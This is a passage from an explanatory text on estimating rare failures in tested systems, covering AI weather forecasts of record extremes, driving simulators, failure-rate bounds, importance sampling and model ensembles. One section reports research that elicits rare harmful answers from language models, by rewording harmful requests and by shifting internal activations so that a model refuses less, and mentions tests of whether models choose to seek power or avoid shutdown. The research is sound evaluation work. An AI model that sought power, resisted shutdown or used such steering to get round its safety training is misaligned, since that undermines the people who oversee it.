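A test that needs fewer resources uses events that broke local records after a model's training period. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The test covered thousands of heat, cold and wind records (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). The AI models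 predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the record. KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe institute involved in the study, quotes one of the researchers calling physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes the inference that AI models cannot extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues tested models that give a single forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the tester selects only the days that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of that average will look too low, and the apparent error grows as the events become more extreme. Suppose the possible temperatures for a day follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The perfect single forecast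 is 38°C. On days that exceed 40°C, the actual temperature averages about 41.1°C, so the forecast looks 3.1°C too low. On days that exceed 42°C, it looks almost 4.8°C too low.

The choice of score has a similar effect. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), HRES predicts record-breaking events much more often than AI models do. It usually scores better when testers look only at events that happened, while AI models usually score better when false alarms count for more. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tested the same three AI models after applying the same statistical correction to every model. In most settings, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes.

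A fairer test measures how much probability a system assigned to a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In weather forecasting, an ensemble is a set of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. The comparison covered weather over land in 2022 and used a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, all four AI systems had lower errors than the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. For wind records, three had errors 16–19% lower and the fourth had errors 29% higher. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat records had shrunk to 2–10%.

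For heat far beyond the old record, the two-day advantage rose to 55–62%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and some probably came from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI systems gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases when such heat did occur, three of the four AI systems had larger errors than the physics-based ensemble.

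The results also depend on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. The figures above use ERA5. All four AI systems were trained on it, but one was also trained on the starting fields of ECMWF's forecasts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used those fields as the truth, the three systems trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble just beyond the old heat record, though they mostly did better further beyond it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) provide a check in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They also found that AI systems that forecast probabilities beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat records, in every region and at every lead time tested, and measurements from weather stations confirmed this.

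These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be common in another, and a model trained on the whole world may have learned from examples there, much as FourCastNet learned from cyclones in other basins. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 178 tropical cyclones, and the two in operational use improved on the physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than globally. But that study did not withhold strong cyclones from training, so it can't show whether newer systems would forecast a kind of storm absent from their training data.

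### Generating scenes that nobody has recorded

A developer can also create extreme events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that let them calculate how each small change in the starting conditions would affect the outcome, then adjusted those conditions step by step. The altered storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012 before it struck the US East Coast, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's.

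In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, a simulator for self-driving cars. According to the company, it builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive 3D environments from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this training lets the World Model simulate situations its cars have never recorded, whereas most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data.

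The World Model accepts written prompts, driving commands and scene layouts. It can also convert ordinary phone or dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place. It produces camera images together with matching lidar data, the distance measurements that the cars make with lasers. Waymo's engineers can vary a scene in three ways:

- They can change the car's own actions, for example to check whether it could safely have kept going where it actually yielded.
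- They can rearrange the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a different time of day, different weather or an entirely new scene in words.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road. A faster version of the model generates longer scenes, such as a drive through a busy neighbourhood.

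The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data, or of how well the car's behaviour in these scenes predicts its behaviour on the road. It also gives no probabilities for the scenes, so an engineer can learn that the car mishandles a scene with an elephant, but not whether this matters more than an error in light rain.

### When the simulator is wrong

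A simulated failure may be impossible in reality. In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. ACAS X makes such blunders less likely by warning pilots of nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator left out the effect of these warnings. In another case, the researchers could not say whether real aircraft would ever be in the starting positions used in the simulation.

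Search makes this problem worse, because a learner rewarded for finding failures will exploit errors in the simulator as readily as weaknesses in the system. This could happen with weather models. In real tropical cyclones, the wind around the centre is in a particular balance with the pressure. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance near the centre of the storm, even when the training data included strong cyclones. A few forecasts from the networks trained without such cyclones did reach 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. A search for the strongest possible storm in that model could find these breakdowns. Similarly, Hakim and Agrawal's altered hurricane is possible in their weather model but may not be possible in the atmosphere.

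Real failures may also be missing from the simulator. Lee and colleagues simulated aircraft with noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so no search could find a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. In Koren and colleagues' simulator, the pedestrian's typical movement did not depend on the approaching car, although a real pedestrian might stop or jump back. Generated scenes can cause false failures or hide real ones. For example, a car may brake too late because the lidar image of an elephant contains an error that no real elephant would produce, or it may pass because the generated elephant is easier to detect than a real one.

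A failure found by search therefore proves that the system has a weakness when it runs in the simulator. Engineers can check whether the weakness is real by replaying the case in a more detailed simulator or, where it is safe, staging it on a test track.

Even with a perfect simulator, testers could not tell from finding a failure how often the system fails. The 18 near-collisions from 100 starting positions do not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters, because the learner was steering the aircraft towards each other. The probability of the most likely failure path does not measure frequency either, since the failure rate is the total probability of all failing paths. Suppose one kind of failure can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another can happen in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 100 million. Adaptive stress testing would return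 the first kind, although the second is 100 times as common. To estimate the rate, testers need a method such as importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

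## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A tester who has seen no failures can still put a limit on how common they are. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each time, and the tester runs n independent tests under the conditions of real use. The chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

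(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A developer who releases the system for a million uses therefore can't rule out 3,000 failures. The real number may be much lower, but these tests alone can't show that.

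Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient had in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. This happens when people read the upper bound as an estimate. The rule also gives a bound that is slightly too high for small samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact formula for small trials, which gives 13.9% for 20 patients, compared with 15% from 3/n.

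The bound covers only failures that the tester would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an automatic checker catches only half of an AI system's failures, 1,000 tests with no detected failures give a bound of 0.6%, not 0.3%.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose a tester builds 1,000 driving tests from 50 scenes, each with 20 small variations, and the car always handles every variation of a scene the same way. The tester then has 50 independent results, so the bound is about 6%.

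A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer fixes the fault, the repaired system is a new one, and the earlier tests are evidence about its failure rate only if the fix changed nothing else that affects that rate.

### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a test. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

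n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With confidence C at 95% and reliability per mile R at 99.9999989%, the required failure-free distance n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the minimum for a car that never causes or suffers a fatal crash during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it was 20% lower than that of human drivers:

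| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

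Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. A safer car's failure rate takes more miles to measure because the car fails less often.

A car safer than human drivers could easily fail the 275-million-mile test, which it passes only by finishing without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 95% chance of failing. One that is twice as safe can expect 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it has about a 78% chance of failing, and even a car ten times as safe has about a 25% chance.

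When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It had driven 50 million of those miles in three months, and at that pace would have passed 275 million in July.

But these miles include at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts every road death, so this one counts even though Waymo's car may not have been at fault. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and Waymo would have needed about 435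 million miles to bring it down to 1.09. Clubic reports that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The mileage also goes back to 2019, so it presumably combines many versions of the software.

Kalra told a congressional subcommittee in 2017 that there was no proven, practical way to establish the safety of autonomous vehicles before widespread use (*Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*). She and Paddock had already suggested supplementing road tests with accelerated testing and simulation.

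### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling makes rare failures cheaper to count by oversampling dangerous conditions. The tester then corrects for this by weighting each failure. Let r(x) be the probability of condition x in real use and t(x) its probability in the tests. F(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)/t(xᵢ).

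This gives the right answer on average, because each condition appears with probability t(x), which cancels the t(x) in the denominator and leaves the sum of r(x)·F(x), the real failure rate.

Suppose 1% of a car's trips are on icy roads, where it fails 2% of the time, and the rest are on dry roads, where it fails once in 10,000 trips. Its real failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.03%. In 10,000 ordinary test trips, the tester would see about three failures. If half of the 10,000 trips are on ice, the expected results are:

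| Road | Real share | Test share | Weight | Expected failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Icy | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 2.00 |

The weighted failures add up to 2.99, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct 0.03%. Without the weights, the tester would report a failure rate of about 1%, more than 30 times too high.

Now suppose the tester runs all 10,000 trips on ice. The expected number of failures is 200, each with a weight of 0.01, so the estimate is 0.02%. This misses the third of real failures that happen off ice, and running more icy trips would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The method works only if t(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail in real use.

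Sampling a condition very rarely is almost as bad. If only 10 of the 10,000 trips are on dry roads, the tester will see no dry-road failure in about 999 of every 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, and will again report about 0.02%. In the remaining repetition, a single failure with a weight of 990 would push the estimate to about 10%. The average over all repetitions is correct, but a tester who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get a misleading result.

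Calculating the weights also requires knowing r(x). If the tester assumes that 1% of real trips are on ice but the true figure is 3%, icy roads contribute three times as many failures as the tester calculated.

### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

In real traffic, a dangerous situation depends on what several drivers do over many seconds, so choosing test probabilities by hand is impractical. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose them. The cars around the test vehicle mostly behave like cars in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The researchers then weight each crash by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability in the test.

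Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost all moments of driving are uneventful and provide no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method dense. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data failed to learn that task.

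In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the test vehicle crashed about 1.6 times in ten million runs in natural traffic. With the trained network controlling the other cars, it crashed 3.2 times in a thousand runs, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rates for different types of collision matched those from natural traffic within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the overall crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 with the new method, about 2,100 times fewer. On other simulated roads, the new method needed about 940 to 2,400 times fewer tests. These figures exclude the computing needed to train the network.

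Feng and colleagues' main claim is a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The upper end comes from two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones. The estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would have needed more than 20 million tests on each in natural traffic. Nobody could run that many track tests, so the researchers could not check these estimates directly, as they did in simulation with 234 million natural drives.

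Another training procedure produced more and more crashes as training continued, but then underestimated the crash rate. This could happen if the network concentrated on a few easy ways of causing crashes and almost stopped sampling the others. Finding many crashes in testing therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

### The riskiest queries

Developers of language models face a similar problem, since they test a model on perhaps a thousand queries before users send it billions. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. This probability shows how close the model came to the behaviour even when a particular answer doesn't contain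 it.

The queries most likely to produce the behaviour often account for much of the risk. If one query in a set of 100,000 produces it half the time and each of the others does so once in a billion tries, the first contributes 0.5 expected failures and the rest together contribute 0.0001. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen queries from this set would miss the dangerous one 99% of the time.

Small probabilities can still add up. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once is

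1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was very dangerous.

To predict the highest probability among many more queries than they had tested, they used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let ψₙ be the score that one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for which the highest scores follow a straight line:

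ln(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b, with a below zero.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in n therefore divides the size of the exponent by 1.5. They assume that this continues, so the exponent becomes about −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. They therefore forecast that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the worst in a test of 1,000 would typically do so about once in 10,000 attempts.

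### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because they could compute this directly. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones.

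The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest probability among 10,000–90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

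An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method did better with larger tests, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten when it used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

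The researchers also ran a more realistic but smaller test, sampling whole answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

Another experiment varied the standing instructions that give a model its role, such as sales or medical assistant, and used multiple-choice questions to check whether the model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when none of the tested instructions has made the bad choice more likely than not, but in those cases the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

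The line is based on only ten scores, so one unusual query can change it considerably. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, so the accuracy of forecasts for millions or billions of queries is unknown.

### Rare answers to a single query

Estimating the probability that a query elicits a full answer normally takes thousands of samples per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this number with importance sampling.

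They first measured how misleading a single answer can be. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to bypass the models' safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next piece of text, then 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one attempt | At least one in 10,000 |
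|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after one attempt, but not after 10,000.

To find rare harmful answers faster, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from this version and multiplied each harmful one by

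(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

An unsafe version that differs too much from the original would rarely produce the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give. To prevent this, the researchers could blend the two models' probabilities for each piece of text, or let the unsafe version begin the answer and the original finish it. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

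The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. A tester with 500 ordinary samples would usually see no harmful answers, and could conclude only that the probability was likely below 0.6%. The researchers also used harmless questions to estimate how often two models flattered users or made things up. In these tests, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling with the same number of samples.

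Rewording the requests greatly changed the estimates. Another language model rewrote each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Some of the lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion, are too small to check with 10,000 samples, but ordinary sampling did produce harmful answers to the riskiest rewordings.

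Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. If G(τ) is the share of queries with a probability of harm no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − G(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy. They split the rewordings at random, so most of the new queries probably closely resembled some in the first set. The second set was also only about 2.3 times as large as the first, a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempted.

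The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers usually lack for commercial models. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the tester can't reliably measure a harm rate of one in 10,000. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first, so they don't show how well the method works for agents that act over many steps.

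### The same inputs in larger numbers

All these calculations assume that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the tests and differ only in number. In importance sampling, the tester may draw from another distribution but must know the deployment distribution to calculate the weights. Jones and colleagues state the assumption but did not test what happens when it fails.

The 3/n bound can be adjusted for a limited shift between the tests and deployment. If no case is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the tests, the bound is ten times as high, so 1,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 3% instead of 0.3%.

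According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and covers only selected cities where it almost never snows. Even a perfect record there would not establish a crash rate for winter driving elsewhere. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so their crash-rate estimates from 190 million tests and from 91,000 tests both exclude driving in snow.

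For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, then updating the forecasts as new queries arrive. This helps when users' habits change slowly, but it helps less when attackers change their queries after seeing the model's responses, or when a more capable model attracts users with tasks that nobody gave the old one.

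## Why combining models reduces error

A developer can make a system fail less often by using an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, called its members. It usually averages their numerical predictions or takes a majority vote between their classifications. This helps more when the members make different mistakes.

### Averaging predictions

Suppose two models estimate the width of a tumour that is 20 millimetres wide. One predicts 19 and the other 27, so their average is 23. The models' squared errors are 1 and 49, which average 25, but the squared error of the average prediction is only 9. The difference of 16 equals the spread of the predictions, measured as their average squared distance from 23, since each lies 4 millimetres away and 4² is 16.

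Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that this always works. Let f₁, …, f_K be the members' predictions, f̄ their average and y the true value. Each member's error has two parts:

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives three terms: the average of (f_i − f̄)², the square (f̄ − y)², and a cross term, 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (f_i − f̄). The cross term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

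(f̄ − y)² = (1/K) · Σ (f_i − y)² − (1/K) · Σ (f_i − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The same holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive and add up to one.

Because the spread can't be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, though it can be larger than the best member's. In the example, the ensemble's squared error is 9 and the first model's is 1, so a developer who knew which model was best would do better to use it alone. But held-out scores often can't show which model is best, as with the 50 copies of one network that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

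Averaging helps little when the members err in the same direction. If the two models predict 26 and 28, their squared errors average 50 and the ensemble's is 49. A developer can measure the spread of the predictions without knowing the right answers. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a large spread proves that the members' average error is large, but a small spread doesn't prove that it is small, because the members may all be wrong by about the same amount.

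Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often wrongly cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work. In this form it applies only to squared error and averaged predictions. Wood and colleagues derive similar results for some other measures of error, each with its own way of combining the members. No such subtraction works for a plain count of wrong answers, where disagreement can help or hurt depending on what the right answer is.

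### How correlation limits the gain

Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. With K members there are K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average error is

(1/K²) · [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

Adding members shrinks only the second term in the brackets. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/K, but if they are identical, ρ is 1 and the variance stays at σ².

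The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance:

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

For nine members with ρ = 0.44, K_eff is 9/4.52, or about 2. Even a thousand such members would have a K_eff below 2.3, because K_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. The example comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which applied the formula, originally from survey statistics, to a panel of nine language models.

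Treating correlated errors as independent also makes a result look too certain, because it underestimates the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ. This factor was about 2.85 for the ten language models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

The variance formula leaves out any error that all the members share on every case. If every model overestimates the width of tumours by 2 millimetres, their average will too, however many models there are.

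### Majority votes

Now suppose three classifiers each make errors on 20% of cases, and the ensemble gives the answer that at least two of them choose. With only two possible answers, the ensemble is wrong when two or three members are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. But suppose the members are independent on only half of the cases, chosen at random. On the other half, they all share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. The correlation between any two members' errors is then 0.5, and the ensemble's error rate is

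0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.104 = 0.152.

More members reduce only the errors on the independent half of the cases:

| Members | Independent errors | Shared draw half the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 10.0% |

The column for independent errors illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of voters vote independently and each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, the majority is more likely to be right when there are more voters. Its probability of being right approaches 1 because the share of correct votes approaches p. If p is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the number of voters grows.

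When members' errors are not independent, a vote may be worse than a single member. For example, suppose three classifiers again have 20% error each, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5. If all three are wrong on 4% of cases, exactly two are wrong on 24% (8% for each pair), and all are right on the remaining 72%, each classifier is wrong on 20% of cases but the majority is wrong on 28%. How well a vote works therefore depends on more than the average pairwise correlation. It also depends on whether errors tend to occur in a narrow majority of members, which outvotes those that are right, or in all members at once.

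### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers relied on independence long before they combined language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and do so independently, at least two will fail on the same case about three times in a million.

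In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with an extensively tested reference program's.

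Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in only about 127 tests.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one considered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. But Knight and Leveson later found that many joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults that affected the same inputs. Joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared course or teacher can't be the whole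 explanation.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and the average group of three programs about 40 times. But if failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about once in a million tests, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

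The criticism came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that students had written them as coursework without a prescribed development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In a later study with six programs, he and his colleagues found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

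Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. They also noted that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates were available. Their strongest evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The experiment used a development method similar to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics worked on the experiment, but its programs' failures were not independent either. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent such failures.

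The objection about size is harder to dismiss, since the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other applications. They rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently and did not reject using several versions. Yet for the most critical systems, that assumption is almost impossible to check. Aviation regulators require some failures to occur no more than once in a billion hours, and by the 3/n rule, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

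The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification.

### Making the members differ

Developers can lower the correlation by training members differently. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, gives each member its own version of the training set. The developer draws n examples at random from the original n, putting each one back before the next draw, so some examples appear several times and others never. The probability that a particular example never appears is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n. Each member therefore learns from about 63% of the distinct examples. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, add variation by making each branch of a tree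 choose from a random selection of the input features.

Boosting trains the members one after another and gives more weight to examples that earlier members got wrong. For large neural networks, different random starting weights are often enough to make the errors partly independent, according to a textbook that Wood and colleagues cite. Developers can also combine different architectures or train members on data from separate sources, such as different hospitals. Negative correlation learning rewards members during training for differing from the ensemble's average, and *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that this method uses Krogh and Vedelsby's formula.

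These methods can make each member worse, for example because it sees less data. Suppose the errors of ten members each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, so the variance of their average is 0.64σ². If bagging raises each member's variance by 10% but lowers the correlation to 0.4, the variance of the average falls to 0.51σ². If the correlation falls only to 0.55, the variance of the average rises to 0.65σ², so bagging makes the ensemble slightly worse.

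Krogh and Vedelsby saw this trade-off in a small experiment. They trained five neural networks to reproduce a simple curve from 200 examples, withholding a different 40 examples from each network. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network trained on all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. They also showed that a member's best weight can be zero if it is too inaccurate or too similar to the others. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against simply maximising the members' differences, which many researchers have tried to do.

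### The floor set by shared difficulty

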